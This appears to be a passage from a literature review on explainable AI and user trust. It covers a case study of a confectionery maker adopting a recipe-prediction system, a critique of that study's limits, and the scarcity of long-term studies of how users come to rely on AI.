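People may not notice when a system gets worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update reduced its performance. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) cites earlier work which found that people could detect subtle changes in a system mainly when they had explanations. But *Assessing Policy Updates* also cites evidence that changed explanations affect how accurate and consistent a system seems. An explanation that changes after an update could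 therefore alert a loan officer to a real problem or make them doubt an improvement. Simply telling users about an update may help restore trust after a failure.

### A confectionery firm that lived with four tensions

Amarilli, Uboldi and colleagues, in *Managing Paradoxical Tensions in the Implementation of Explainable AI for Product Innovation*, followed a global confectionery maker, which they call SweetCo, from September 2023 to December 2024. The firm was introducing Maia, a system that predicts the properties of new recipes and shows which ingredients influence them. The researchers conducted 21 interviews and observed more than 20 meetings. They identified four tensions:

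| Tension | How it arose | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|
| Automation and judgement | Maia could simulate recipes quickly, but some specialists worried that it would displace their expertise | Treated its recipes as starting points and used specialists' findings to refine it |
| Transparency and complexity | Complex models predicted better, but staff would not trust unexplained results | Added charts of each ingredient's influence, with different levels of detail |
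| Speed and accuracy | Simulation saved time but could not fully replace tasting | Made and tested only the most promising recipes |
| Standardisation and customisation | Models work best with consistent data, but rules and ingredients vary between countries | Started with a narrow range of products and added local limits later |

Specialists could check the charts against what they knew. If Maia showed that an ingredient strongly affected viscosity and this seemed wrong, they could investigate. The firm cut physical trials per product from about 150 to fewer than 30, and time to market from seven months to two.

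A single case like this can show that the four tensions exist together in a real project and how staff work with them, but not how common they are or whether the explanations caused the savings. Maia's simulations could have reduced the trials without any explanations. Only the tension between transparency and complexity is specifically about explaining. The researchers also helped design the system, and three of the four authors work for an AI company. They used the same theory of paradox from which Abedin took the criteria for opposing effects. In that theory, tensions are lasting conditions to manage, so their conclusion that the tensions persisted partly reflects their choice of theory.

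SweetCo was also a favourable setting because the specialists and their managers all wanted recipes that worked and could test a prediction by making a prototype. A bank and an applicant it has refused share fewer goals, and neither can easily test whether the refusal was right.

### Few studies follow users for months

Amarilli and colleagues mainly studied the introduction of Maia, and they call for research on its long-term effects. Such research is scarce across the field. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025) lists practical reasons, such as the difficulty of keeping participants and fixing software faults during a long trial. Trust can change even over a short series of tasks. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), it fell when people repeatedly saw misleading explanations and recovered after runs of correct ones.

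Some longer studies follow developers more than users. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) tracked a team for 18 months as it worked out what its medical system needed to explain, but only three clinicians tested the result. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites a year-long study of AI use among cancer specialists as evidence that long-term consequences may differ from what people report at first.

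*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes two more studies of repeated use. In one, how chess players engaged with AI feedback determined whether they improved. In the other, logistics professionals came to trust a system over time although they recognised its imperfections. Neither study shows whether a loan officer who has worked with explanations for a year could still judge an application without them.
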